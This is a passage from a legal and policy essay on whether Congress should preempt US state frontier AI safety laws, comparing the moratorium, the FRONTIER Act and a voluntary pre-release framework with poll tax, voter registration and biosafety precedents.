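The March framework was much vaguer about what federal law should require. The administration told Congress not to create any new rulemaking body for AI. For frontier models, it asked only that national security agencies have the expertise to understand what the models can do, and that they plan for the dangers in consultation with developers. It proposed no duty to publish a safety framework, report incidents or submit to audits. Just Security's *Beware the AI Preemption Trap* called the document "thin on details". If Congress had enacted it as written, states would have lost their power over development, and no comparable federal duties would have replaced theirs.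 The resulting state gap would have covered most of what the California, New York and Illinois acts regulate.

Supporters of a single standard could still cite the poll tax in their favor. Holland's compromise put the same voters under two sets of rules. Virginia used the split to burden people who had not paid the tax, and the problem ended only when *Harper* extended the ban to state elections.

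But *Harper* stopped states from burdening voters and left them free to protect voters however else they liked. By stopping states from burdening developers, the March framework would also have stopped them from protecting their residents against those developers. The comparison holds only if one sees a state AI law as a burden, as Trump does, rather than as a protection.

### The moratorium and the Senate talks

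Congress first tried to override state AI laws without replacing them. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill containing a ten-year moratorium. Under the wording that Hung (2026) quotes, no state or local government could enforce "any law or regulation regulating artificial intelligence models", AI systems or automated decision systems.

The proposal became narrower in the Senate. Cruz originally wanted to enforce it by denying states that regulated AI access to a $42 billion broadband fund, according to Reuters' *US Senate debates whether to adopt revised state AI regulation ban* (2025). Its backers later renamed it a "temporary pause", exempted laws of general application and tied the penalty to a new $500 million in broadband money. The Center for American Progress (2025), a liberal think tank, warned that the revised wording probably still put the whole fund at risk. Cruz then agreed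 with Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, on a five-year version that let states make rules on children's online safety and on artists' image and likeness.

According to IAPP's *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law as compromise falls through*, many opponents argued that the weaker version would still hurt consumers, at a time when Congress had passed little on AI beyond a law on sexually explicit deepfakes. Blackburn then abandoned her compromise. She said that until Congress passed federal laws on children's safety and online privacy, "we can't block states from making laws that protect their citizens". On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip the moratorium from the bill.

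The margin overstates the opposition to preemption. Only one senator voted to keep the moratorium, so nearly all of its former supporters must have voted to remove it once they knew it would lose. The vote does show that the Senate would not displace state law without something in return. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, reviewed the history of preemption and likewise found that Congress does not typically displace state law without a federal replacement.

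There was also a procedural reason to offer a replacement. A budget bill can pass the Senate with a simple majority, but most other bills need enough support to overcome a filibuster. Bullock calculated in November 2025 that Republicans would need the votes of seven Democratic senators. They tried that month to attach preemption to the annual defence bill, but failed.

Cruz's own plan at the time offered Democrats little. His September 2025 framework included a promise to "Prevent a Patchwork of Burdensome AI Regulation", according to Roll Call's *Ted Cruz looks to advance Trump AI strategy with new framework* (2025). Its companion bill, the SANDBOX Act, would have made it easier to use AI in new ways that outdated federal rules hindered, he explained in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz*. Together, the two would have reduced regulation at both the state and federal levels.

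The House draft of June 2026 was the first prominent proposal to pair preemption with substantial duties for frontier developers. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) called it the best chance yet for significant federal action, but reported opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups. A safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

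Meanwhile, the White House was working with Blackburn on a different package that would have combined preemption with protections for children and creators. Axios' *White House, Hill relaunch effort to block state AI laws* (2026) described this as a sign that the House draft was probably not the bill through which that Congress would set AI policy.

By September a third proposal had overtaken both. Cruz was negotiating a bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat from Minnesota, and John Thune, the Republican majority leader. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises its terms from a Reuters report. Developers of the most advanced models would have a duty of care, requiring them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge those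 decisions in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws.

People involved in a bipartisan AI safety bill told Gold (2026) that it was the only bill with a chance before 2027 and that the senators might introduce it within a week (*Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*). A day later, Gold (2026) reported that the negotiators disagreed over how far the bill should go (*Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*). One dispute was over who would run the safety tests, with Klobuchar insisting that developers work with government experts.

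Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled by the end of the month. Cruz told them, "we don't yet have bipartisan agreement on that bill", and said the committee could not take it up before the election. The senators had published no text by mid-September, so outsiders could not tell how much state law the bill would displace.

Cruz had moved from a moratorium that imposed no federal duties to a Senate bill that created stronger federal powers than those in the three state acts, which rely on disclosure, incident reports and, in Illinois, audits. Both would count as "one national standard". The moratorium would have left a regulatory gap by design, while the Senate bill would have done so only if it covered fewer developers or dangers than the laws it displaced, or if federal officials failed to use their new powers.

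### How far the state laws differ

The frontier AI laws enacted so far give weak support to the claim that states have created a patchwork. CSIS found that these laws share a core with each other and with European rules. Several of the largest differences it recorded involve bills that failed. California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have imposed duties on auditors and on companies that supply computing power. It would also have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, a "kill switch" provision that none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York includes.

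Outside audit requirements had a similar history. New York's bill originally included one, but legislators dropped it after fierce opposition. California's legislature added one to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the final text. Only Illinois enacted an audit requirement. CSIS concluded that states had tested a range of approaches, and that the strictest had failed while the moderate ones had become law.

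The remaining differences look manageable for a large company. A developer that meets New York's deadlines for incident reports would also meet the other two states' deadlines, although it would have to send the reports to different offices. The requirement to publish a safety framework also appears easy to meet, if xAI's cursory document is enough for California.

Trump's concern for start-ups hardly applies to these laws, because few start-ups will train a model large enough to be covered, and even fewer will have enough revenue to trigger most of the demanding duties.

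His complaint is more plausible for AI law as a whole. States have introduced hundreds of AI bills in the past few years, and many of them concern ordinary business uses of AI, where small firms do bear the cost. Bullock expected most of the bills to fail and the great majority of the rest to impose no meaningful burden on AI developers. He acknowledged that critics considered Colorado's law burdensome and hard to comply with. Colorado itself later replaced that law with a lighter one, though under federal pressure, after xAI sued and the Justice Department joined the case.

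The evidence for convergence also has limits. CSIS compared the texts of laws, which doesn't show how much compliance costs, and its analysis stopped in June 2026. California has since enacted two more laws, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. SB 813 requires a state agency to designate private "independent verification organizations" to assess the risks of new frontier models, and AB 1405 requires the same agency to set up a registry of AI auditors. Illinois will have its own yearly audits from 2028. If the two states adopt different standards, a developer could need two outside assessments of the same safety practices. The patchwork argument is therefore stronger as a prediction about future state laws than as a description of current ones.

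If the enacted state laws largely agree, Congress could copy their common terms into a national standard, and residents of California or New York might notice little change at first. The states would mainly lose the power to pass new AI laws of their own.

### A federal floor

Supporters of a floor most want to keep that power. States have so far moved much faster than Congress. California, New York and Illinois enacted frontier laws between September 2025 and July 2026, and California added its two further laws within weeks of Congress returning from its summer recess. Congress passed no frontier safety law in that time.

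Supporters also argue that many harms from AI are local. *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn't Cut States off*, a state senator's essay from the New York State Senate, opposed the 2025 moratorium with examples of discriminatory lending, unsafe self-driving vehicles and intrusive monitoring at work. Twenty states had passed laws on deepfakes in election campaigns, and the moratorium would have blocked them without replacing them. The senator also objected that it would have stopped states from making AI companies liable for catastrophic damage they helped to cause. The senator argued that the federal government should not take control of all AI policy when it had "fallen down on the job".

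These examples are stronger against the moratorium than against a standard limited to frontier development. Congress could forbid states to regulate how a company trains its models and still let them punish a lender that discriminates. But regulation of training is hard to separate from regulation of local harms, because a developer can sometimes prevent a local harm only by changing how it trains the model. Supporters of a floor would avoid this problem by leaving state law in force for both training and local harms.

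Their third argument is that the federal government might not enforce its own rule. In July 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that lobbies for AI safeguards, made a version of this argument in its statement *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*. The bill would rely on private organisations to check developers' safety work, and the group's president, Brad Carson, expected that system to take years to set up. Yet the bill would block state laws immediately and set no date for the preemption to end, which the statement described as "permanently tying the hands of states on AI laws". The group did not reject the bill and credited its sponsors with fixing some earlier problems. A federal floor would meet the group's objection, but so would a clause that delayed preemption until the federal system worked.

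State officials have political and institutional reasons to agree. Attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia, including two Republicans, opposed the FCC's efforts to preempt state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*. Attorneys general enforce the main penalties in all three state frontier acts, so they have some knowledge of the issue and also an interest in the outcome, since preemption would take that work away from them.

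Jung reports that Representative Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat who co-chairs a House commission on AI, has denounced "any and all efforts" to preempt states. He also cites Anthropic's argument that any preemption should be "construed narrowly", with doubts resolved in the states' favour. Anthropic's position is closer to Bullock's than to Foushee's, but it is notable because the state laws regulate the company.

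Other advocates of federal law would rather set the question of preemption aside. Fortune's August 2026 op-ed *Congress needs an AI framework now* warned that the quarrel over preemption could derail legislation the country needs. If Congress took that advice and passed safety duties with no preemption clause, the federal law would probably work as a floor, because state laws would survive unless they conflicted with it.

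A federal floor might not pass, though. The Carnegie Endowment found that federal regulation is most likely when people who want rules can make a deal with an industry that fears multiplying state requirements more than one federal rule. A floor would add a federal regulator without removing any existing ones, so companies that now support a federal standard would have less reason to.

The Twenty-Fourth Amendment is a good precedent for supporters of a floor, since it set a minimum for federal elections and left every state free to abolish its own poll tax. States also made much of the progress themselves. Six of the eleven Southern states that once had the tax dropped it before Congress acted. But the amendment did little for citizens of the states least willing to exceed the minimum, such as Virginia and Mississippi, which kept their taxes for state elections until the Supreme Court intervened.

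A state's AI law could protect people in other states, whereas Vermont's repeal of its poll tax did nothing for Virginians. When California requires a developer to assess a model for catastrophic risk, everyone the model might harm could benefit, wherever they live. Because of this "Sacramento effect," which critics object to, a federal floor might protect people in inactive states better than the amendment did, as long as at least one large state goes further than Congress and developers don't make separate models for its residents.

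### Displacing only what federal law replaces

Bullock argues in *AI Federalism* that the scope of preemption should match the scope of the federal policy that comes with it. He gives the example of a federal bill that protects whistleblowers at AI companies and requires frontier developers to be transparent about their models. Such a bill could displace the parts of SB 53 that do the same things, and similar laws in other states. It should not preempt state laws on self-driving cars, because it would put nothing in their place.

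He bases this mainly on how American governments divided authority over earlier technologies. Towns regulated electricity at first, and states took over the main role from 1907. After courts struck down state rules on interstate sales, Congress took charge of interstate transmission and wholesale prices in 1935 and left retail sales to the states. By then more than half of American homes had electricity, so Congress had decades of experience to draw on. Courts later held that federal law displaced state rules on building and operating nuclear plants, but many other state laws on the plants survived.

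Bullock accepts that Congress may sometimes want no regulation at either level. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 barred states from regulating airlines' "rates, routes, or services" while reducing federal controls. But Congress had decided that competition would serve passengers better on those matters, and it left alone state laws on lost luggage, airport zoning and much else. In his view, the backers of the 2025 moratorium had made no such decision. Most of them said that federal rules would come later. He thought preemption would make those rules less likely, because Congress could no longer offer it in exchange for them.

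Bullock lists several reasonable objections to this gradual method. Congress passed a series of narrow laws in the last century, but it may now be too polarised to do so again. States may also impose bad rules early, and those rules can be hard to remove once companies and officials have adapted to them. Bullock answers that this danger was speculative, because as of November 2025 no state AI law in force placed a significant burden on developers. A harmful state law would give Congress a concrete reason to displace that kind of law.

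Bullock argues that Congress should start building federal regulatory capacity now because an agency cannot acquire the skills to regulate AI in days or months. He reasons that AI could have extremely serious consequences for national security within ten years, and possibly within two, and that serious regulation may then become necessary. He thinks the federal government would almost certainly have to do that work, because it has far more expertise and money than any state and is the only body that people could realistically trust with such high-stakes projects.

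Auditing is his main example. Illinois requires auditors to follow "generally accepted" standards, but frontier AI auditing is too new to have many. A federal agency with power to write rules could license auditors, set minimum requirements and control conflicts of interest.

Bullock (2026) and his co-author Christoph Winter call the wider strategy "radical optionality". They want governments to gather information and hire experts now, but to avoid heavy regulation until governments know more about the risks. Bullock notes that Britain's AI Security Institute receives ten times the funding of its American counterpart. He admits that a libertarian might worry that a government given these tools would imagine problems to use them on.

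The capacity argument supports a federal law but not, by itself, preemption. Congress could fund an agency, give it rulemaking power and leave every state law in force. Bullock includes preemption in his proposal to win enough votes, and he thinks a one-for-one exchange would be fair. He expects most of the AI safety community, and several other groups that opposed the June draft, to support it or become neutral if its preemption clause clearly covered only the state frontier acts. He opposed the draft as written because he thought courts would read the clause more broadly than that. The draft would also have blocked laws that states might pass between 2027 and 2029, when the risks may be clearer and political support for regulation stronger.

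Replacing a state duty with a matching federal one can still fail in practice. If Congress replaced a state's audit requirement with a federal one that took three years to start, nobody would be auditing developers in the meantime. Carson's complaint about the FRONTIER Act therefore applies to Bullock's rule as well, and the federal duty has to start when the state duty ends. Enforcement quality also matters. Bullock recognises that the Commerce Department might enforce the law badly at first, but he thinks a legal structure would still be worth having when a later crisis created the will to use it. A state that had given up a law it was enforcing could be worse off under that arrangement.

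The Twenty-Fourth Amendment came close to Bullock's rule. It displaced state poll taxes only in the elections it covered and left other voting qualifications alone. The Supreme Court was still able to extend the ban to state elections two years after ratification, which fits his preference for settling such questions in stages. But the amendment also shows a weakness of a matched exchange, which does nothing about conduct outside the federal rule. Until the Court ruled, Virginians still had to pay to vote for governor because their legislature chose to keep the tax in state elections.

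In *Harman*, the Court forbade even a "milder substitute" for the poll tax, so Virginia could not reimpose the burden in another form. Judges might treat a narrow preemption clause similarly and strike down state laws that indirectly reimposed a displaced duty. That would keep states from evading the exchange, but it could also invalidate state laws that the drafters meant to leave alone.

### What the disagreement depends on

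The three positions reflect different values, but they also rest on different predictions about how far state laws will diverge, how well federal officials would enforce a replacement, and how soon Congress would correct it.

A single federal standard is more useful if states' requirements diverge. The new audit systems in California and Illinois will be the best early test of whether they do. If a developer can use one assessment in both states, keeping state law will add only a modest burden, and a federal floor will appeal more even to industry. If each state demands its own tests on its own schedule, companies will have good reason to object, and overriding at least the state audit rules will be easier to justify.

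The record on federal enforcement is mixed. Trump's December order gave several agencies until 11 March 2026 to complete tasks he considered urgent. Only the Justice Department met the deadline, according to Jung. By late June the Commerce Department still had not published its list of onerous state laws, and the Federal Trade Commission had not issued its statement on which state rules federal law overrides. These tasks supported deregulation, and agencies that struggled with them might find it even harder to audit frontier developers.

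However, the administration can act quickly when it is alarmed. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities without human help. According to CSIS, the White House then briefly considered government review of the most capable models before release, but settled in June for a voluntary scheme. That same month, the White House used export controls against Anthropic. Supporters of a national standard can cite these events as proof of federal power, while supporters of a floor can cite them as proof that this power depends on who is alarmed and when.

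Any federal law will leave something out, so the choice also depends on how quickly Congress would notice and fix the omission. Blocking state laws in the meantime carries little risk if the fix would come within a year or two, but the record so far gives little reason to expect that. By the end of September 2026, sixteen months after the House passed the moratorium, Congress had passed neither a national standard nor a floor. Holland's poll tax amendment took thirteen years to pass the Senate, and its wording barely changed in that time.

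A time limit would reduce the damage from a slow Congress, because states would regain their powers automatically. The June draft set the limit at three years. Bullock, writing in November 2025, suggested that two might be safer, since OpenAI had not yet released ChatGPT three years earlier.

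## Whom a federal AI rule would leave out

In 1962 Congress doubted that a statute could abolish the poll tax, so it proposed a constitutional amendment. The amendment left out state elections because its sponsor wanted to exclude them. A federal AI law would face fewer constitutional doubts, because Congress can regulate private AI developers in every state by ordinary statute. If a federal rule omits some of them, Congress will have either chosen the omission or overlooked it. Congress can also regulate state agencies and state universities, but this is harder because it may have to name them in the statute, and it cannot make state governments do the regulating.

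### Private developers

The commerce power covers some activity that never leaves one state and involves no sale. The usual modern example is the Supreme Court's *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005). In 2002 federal agents destroyed six marijuana plants that Diane Monson was growing in California for her back pain. County officers had concluded that state law allowed her use, but the federal Controlled Substances Act banned it. Monson and another patient, Angel Raich, argued that Congress had no power over plants that nobody had bought, sold or taken across a state line.

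They lost six to three. Justice John Paul Stevens relied on *Wickard v. Filburn* (1942), in which the Court had let Congress limit the wheat a farmer grew for his own use because all such wheat together affects the national market, even if one farmer's share does not. Stevens therefore asked only whether Congress had a rational basis for thinking that the whole class of activity substantially affects interstate commerce. If Congress had one, courts could not excuse individual members of the class as too trivial. He accepted that home-grown marijuana could leak into the illegal market, and that exempting it would leave "a gaping hole" in the federal ban.

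The commerce power has limits. The Court struck down a federal ban on guns near schools in 1995 and a federal right to sue over gender-motivated violence in 2000, because neither law regulated economic activity. The *Raich* dissenters thought the majority had left these limits too weak, and Justice Sandra Day O'Connor warned that little might remain of the idea that Congress has only the powers the Constitution lists. In 2012 five justices added that Congress cannot use the commerce power to make people enter a market.

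Training a frontier model is much more obviously commerce than growing six cannabis plants at home. Developers spend billions of dollars on chips and electricity and sell the result in every state. The hardest case involving a private developer would be a company that trained a model on its own machines in one state and never released it. Even then, Congress could reasonably conclude that someone might steal the model or that it might attack computers elsewhere, and that exempting unreleased models would undermine the rest of the law. Under *Raich*, that conclusion would very probably be enough to let Congress regulate the company.

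Congress can also write a statute that uses less than its full power. The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a frontier developer as "an entity operating in interstate or foreign commerce", and a foundation model as one "made available or used" in such commerce. Courts usually read "in commerce" more narrowly than "affecting commerce", the phrase Congress uses to regulate as far as the Constitution allows. In *Circuit City v. Adams* (2001), the Supreme Court relied on that difference when it held that an exemption for workers "engaged in" commerce covered only transport workers.

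A company with an unreleased model could argue that the bill does not apply because nobody has used the model in interstate commerce. The argument is weak, because the bill also requires large developers to explain how they decide whether to use a model internally. That duty would make little sense if unreleased models fell outside the bill. But Congress could prevent the argument by writing "in or affecting" commerce.

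### State agencies and universities

Few public bodies could train a frontier model today. A public cluster of 1,000 high-end chips would need about three years to reach the 10^26 threshold. A large state could afford a cluster of 10,000, which would need about four months. New York already has Empire AI, and SB 53 set up a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for California.

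A university might also become a frontier developer by modifying somebody else's model. Like SB 53, the House of Representatives bill includes in its total the computing used for later changes that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". If a state university fine-tunes a very large model whose weights a company has published, the definition is unclear on whether the company's computing counts towards the university's total. If it does, the university would have trained a frontier model with a small fraction of the effort.

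Congress may regulate a state that does the same things as a private business. In *Garcia v. San Antonio Metropolitan Transit Authority* (1985), the Supreme Court held 5–4 that federal minimum wage and overtime rules applied to a city's public bus system. The Court overturned a 1976 decision that had protected states' "traditional governmental functions" from such rules, because judges had found no workable way to identify those functions. The majority thought states should rely mainly on their influence in Congress for protection.

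*Reno v. Condon* (2000) is closer to AI because it concerned information. Some states were selling the names, addresses and photographs of licensed drivers, and Congress restricted the practice in 1994. South Carolina objected that Congress was giving orders to a state. The Court unanimously upheld the law because it regulated states as owners of databases and did not require them to pass laws or police their own citizens. The law also bound private companies that resold the data, so the Court did not have to decide whether Congress may regulate states alone. A federal AI law that put the same duties on public and private developers would fit this precedent well.

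The greater risk is that Congress would forget to mention public bodies. In *Gregory v. Ashcroft* (1991), Missouri judges argued that a state rule making them retire at 70 violated the federal law against age discrimination. The Supreme Court ruled against them because Congress had not made it plain that the law covered state judges. The Court requires such clarity when a federal law would upset the usual balance between the federal government and the states, as a law controlling who can be a state judge would. In a separate line of cases, the Court presumes that the word "person" in a statute does not include a state.

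The FRONTIER Act uses "entity", which is broader than "person", but its definitions don't explain the word or mention states. A court might well read it to include a state university, since running a computing cluster is more like running a bus service than choosing judges. A state's lawyers would have a good argument against that reading, because the bill counts a developer's affiliates, meaning bodies under common control, when measuring its size. If a state university counted as an entity, it might have to add in the revenue of much of the state government. That odd result suggests that the drafters were thinking only of companies.

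If a court accepted the state's reply, state law might not cover the agency either. New York's RAISE Act covers only nongovernmental organisations, so a New York agency that trained a frontier model would have no duties under either law. Congress could prevent this by adding "including any agency or instrumentality of a State" to the definition, although the main duties would still depend on size thresholds that few public projects would reach.

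Even with a clear definition, a federal AI law could be enforced differently against states and private companies. Under *Seminole Tribe v. Florida* (1996), Congress cannot use its commerce power to let private people sue an unwilling state for money, though the federal government can still sue states. If a state university's model injured people, they might have to rely on federal officials to enforce the law against the university, whereas Congress could let them sue a private company directly.

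State agencies that only use AI have no duties under the bill, which applies to organisations that train frontier models. A welfare office that buys access to one of these models to screen applications is not covered, and neither is a bank that does the same. State governments can still set rules for their own offices.

### What Congress cannot order states to do

If a federal rule leaves a gap, Congress cannot fill it in the most direct way, by ordering the states to legislate. The Supreme Court ruled this out in *New York v. United States* (1992), when it struck down a law that required states either to legislate on radioactive waste or to take ownership of it. *Printz v. United States* (1997) concerned a federal gun law that made local police chiefs run background checks on buyers until a national system was ready. The Court held by five votes to four that Congress could not make state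 and local officers carry out a federal programme, even if the task was simple and lasted only a few years.

Therefore, Congress could not require Texas to pass its own version of SB 53, or order Illinois's emergency agency to receive reports under a federal AI law. It could invite states to help, as the FRONTIER Act does by letting state attorneys general opt in to receive certain reports and referrals from the federal system.

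The same principle limits how Congress may forbid state laws. In 1992 Congress barred most states from authorising sports betting. New Jersey legalised it anyway, and in *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018) the Supreme Court sided with the state, holding that Congress cannot forbid a legislature to pass a law, just as it cannot order it to pass one. Justice Samuel Alito distinguished this from ordinary preemption, which regulates private parties. When Congress barred states from regulating airline fares, for example, it gave airlines a federal right to set them. A clause that displaces state AI laws therefore needs to give developers a federal right or duty. Most proposals could probably pass this test, but a bare command to state legislatures might not.

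Congress can also use money to influence states. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Court let it withhold 5% of certain highway funds from states with a drinking age below 21. In 2012, however, the Court stopped Congress from threatening to withhold all Medicaid money from states that refused to expand the programme. Congress could offer states grants to inspect AI developers or to apply federal safety standards in their own agencies, but some states would decline.

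### Federal purchases and federal systems

Some federal AI rules leave people out because they deliberately cover only the government. In July 2025, President Trump signed an order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government" alongside the plan described in the law firm Arnold & Porter's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025). The order required agencies to buy only language models that met two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Trump added that the government should be hesitant to regulate what models do in the private market.

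The White House budget office had issued broader instructions that April. Before agencies used AI for a "high-impact" purpose, such as deciding who receives a benefit, they had to test the system and assess its likely effects. They also had to monitor it afterwards and provide suitable human oversight. The instructions applied only to federal agencies, so someone applying for a federal pension had substantial protections that a person applying for state assistance might lack, even if both agencies used the same model.

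A purchasing rule can still help people who never deal with the federal government. If an agency required a developer to remove dangerous knowledge from a model during training, every other customer would probably get the safer model too, since few companies would train it twice. Other customers are much less likely to benefit when the developer can meet the agency's terms by changing settings or instructions in the government's copy. Developers also build separate versions when a government customer is worth the effort, as Anthropic did in 2025 for national security agencies.

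The White House's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, made a similar distinction on cyber defence. Trump ordered the military and civilian agencies to strengthen their systems within 30 days. For state and local authorities, rural hospitals and local utilities, he asked officials only to make defensive tools easier to obtain, including frontier models where appropriate, and states were free to decline them.

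### The voluntary framework

The same order created the voluntary framework. Trump gave officials from the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency 60 days, until 1 August, to design it. The NSA's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. A developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

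The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) pointed out that participation is voluntary for developers. According to the lobbying firm BGR (2026), Trump had rejected an earlier draft that would have allowed the government up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14. The 30-day limit matters less than it seems to, because a company that finds it too long can refuse to take part. Under the order, this part also cannot be read as authorising a mandatory licence.

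The framework therefore binds no developer. Even when companies volunteer, it leaves out some dangers. The NSA selects models for their cyber abilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking might not qualify. The 30-day window depends on a planned release, so a model that a company keeps for its own use may never enter the process. And because the test is classified, outsiders cannot check which models the NSA has missed.

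In practice, companies may feel less free to refuse than the order suggests. The government imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 ten days after Trump signed the order, and Bullock objects that the company got no due process. A developer that remembers this may well cooperate. But a company cannot know in advance what would provoke such action, and the public cannot be sure the government would act against another company.

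### Mississippi's two registers

Like the Twenty-Fourth Amendment, the National Voter Registration Act of 1993 covered only federal elections, so a state could have one electorate for those and another for its own. The Act made states offer simpler ways to register, such as on a driving licence application. States could use one registration system for both kinds of election, and most did.

Mississippi began to do so on 1 January 1995. Its provisional plan, described in the Supreme Court's *Young v. Fordice* (1997), simplified registration for both federal and state elections. The Justice Department approved the plan on 1 February. But the legislature had not passed the bill to change state law to match, and on 10 February officials went back to the old rules for state elections. By then they had registered as many as 4,000 people under the plan. From then on, a Mississippian who registered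 under the federal act could vote for president but had to register again to vote for governor.

Because of its history of excluding Black voters, Mississippi needed federal approval under the Voting Rights Act before it changed its voting procedures. The state argued that returning to its old rules did not require approval, but the Supreme Court unanimously disagreed on 31 March 1997. Mississippi asked for approval in July, and the Justice Department refused in September, finding that the changes did not meet the Voting Rights Act's standards. In 1998, the Mississippi Legislature sent the governor *Senate Bill 2115*, which included a provision to put people registered under the federal registration act on the ordinary rolls.

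Congress had twice expected states to adopt a single system to avoid the nuisance of running two, but Mississippi kept two both times. With AI, developers would bear most of the cost of a split. A company that faced strict federal rules for some customers and none for others would have to decide whether a second model was worth building. Because training is so expensive, the company would have a stronger reason than Mississippi had to apply one standard to everyone. But it could still save money by limiting cheaper precautions, such as monitoring or outside testing, to the customers for whom the law required them.

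The legal comparison is weaker. Congress limited the 1993 act to federal elections because its clearest power over elections covers only those, whereas its commerce power has no similar division. Federal officials could also block Mississippi's change under an older civil rights law, but no federal statute requires states to seek approval before they weaken or repeal an AI law.

### Arizona's federal-only voters

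Arizona's two registers have lasted much longer. Piovezan's *One Voter, Two Electorates* (2026) traces them to 2004, when the state's voters required anyone registering to vote to show documents proving citizenship, such as a passport or birth certificate. Applicants using the federal registration form only have to swear, under penalty of perjury, that they are citizens. In *Arizona v. Inter Tribal Council of Arizona* (2013), the Supreme Court held that the state had to accept that form for federal elections without further proof.

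Arizona accepted the federal form for federal elections and kept its document rule for state elections. Unlike Mississippi, it did not need federal approval, because the Supreme Court had disabled the approval system in *Shelby County v. Holder*, eight days after *Inter Tribal Council*. Someone who registers without the documents can now vote for Congress but not for the state legislature if the state cannot confirm their citizenship from its own records.

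The Arizona Secretary of State's *Federal Only Registrants as of June 22, 2026* (2026) counts 43,894 federal-only registrants, more than three-quarters of them in Maricopa County, which includes Phoenix. Of the total, 12,190 lack only proof of residency and 31,704 lack proof of citizenship, including 4,996 who lack both. Votebeat (2025) put the total at about 35,000 in February 2025, and AP (2026) gives just over 19,000 for 2023. AP counted only active voters, while the state's 2026 figure includes inactive ones, so these numbers do not show that the group doubled.

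The legislature tried to tighten the rules in 2022, and courts have since ruled both ways. In August 2024 the Supreme Court voted five to four to let Arizona enforce part of the new law while the case continued. People without proof of citizenship could no longer register with the state form, even as federal-only voters, but could still use the federal form (Axios, *Supreme Court*, 2024). In February 2025 a federal appeals court ruled against the state on the same point.

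The Supreme Court agreed on 29 June to hear *Republican National Committee v. Mi Familia Vota* (2026) and set argument for 8 December, according to the case's docket. The justices will decide whether Arizona may demand proof of citizenship from people who use the state form, and whether it may cancel the registrations of noncitizens within 90 days of a federal election. They took up no question about the federal form, so the federal-only category will probably survive whichever side wins. For now, if two citizens without proof of citizenship apply at the same county office, one on the state form and one on the federal form, only the one who uses the federal form will be able to vote for president.

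An AI rule could produce similar results if its duties depended on how a customer obtained a model. The same model might need a safety test if a company sold it to a federal agency but not if a hospital bought it. Arizona's experience suggests that such a division can affect many people and last for years. But Arizona uses the split to demand more of its voters, while a state with a stricter AI law would demand more of developers, often for its residents' benefit. The comparison helps show how a split arises but is little help in judging whether a particular state law is good.

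### Biosafety rules that depend on funding

Rules for biological research are the closest of the three comparisons, because Congress could have used the commerce power but the government often chose to rely on funding instead. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, issued safety guidelines for experiments that combine DNA from different organisms. The guidelines cover all such experiments at any institution that receives NIH money for this work, including privately funded ones. The main penalty for violating them is losing grants. A company that takes no federal money can follow the guidelines, but usually no federal rule requires it to.

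A similar federal policy, published in 2014, required research institutions to review experiments that someone might misuse. It covered 15 dangerous agents and toxins and seven types of experiment, but applied only to institutions that received federal money for life sciences research. The government acknowledged this gap in May 2025, almost half a century after the first guidelines. Trump told officials to replace a successor policy and, within 180 days, to draw up a strategy for dangerous research that had no federal funding. He also asked them to propose legislation wherever they lacked the authority to carry out the strategy.

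Congress had already closed part of this gap. A 2002 law requires anyone in the country who possesses certain dangerous pathogens or toxins to register with the government, regardless of who pays for the work. Some cities had acted earlier. In 1977, Cambridge, Massachusetts, made the NIH guidelines binding on all laboratories in the city, including private ones.

A rule tied to federal research grants would leave out a larger share of the danger in AI than it does in biology. Universities that depend on these grants do much of the country's biological research, so the NIH can influence many of the relevant laboratories. But private companies train nearly all frontier models and fund them with investment and sales revenue. The rule would mostly cover universities, which are least able to afford a frontier model.

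The table compares these rules by whom they leave out.

| Type of rule | Example | Whom it binds | Whom it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nationwide duties on developers | FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Private frontier developers in every state | Developers below the size limits Congress chooses; possibly state bodies, unless Congress names them |
| Federal purchasing and use | July 2025 order on language models; April 2025 budget office instructions | Federal agencies and, through contracts, their suppliers | State agencies, private buyers, and developers with no federal contract |
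| Voluntary access before release | June 2026 framework | No developer | Developers that decline; models with weak cyber abilities; models that companies never release |
| Conditions on federal funding | NIH guidelines; 2014 research policy | Institutions that accept the money | Privately funded laboratories and companies |
| Federal elections only | Twenty-Fourth Amendment; 1993 registration act | Officials running federal elections | Citizens voting in state elections, unless the state extends the rule |

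## Whether a partial rule gets completed, and by whom

A federal rule that leaves some people out does less harm if somebody soon extends it to them. The Supreme Court banned poll taxes in state elections 26 months after the Twenty-Fourth Amendment banned them in federal ones. This precedent supports accepting a partial AI rule only if the amendment helped bring about the wider ban, and legal scholars disagree about whether it did.

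### The amendment as a stepping stone

The case for a partial rule depends on three claims about the 1960s: no broader ban could have passed in 1962, the narrow ban made a full ban more likely, and the justices in *Harper* were responding at least partly to that change.

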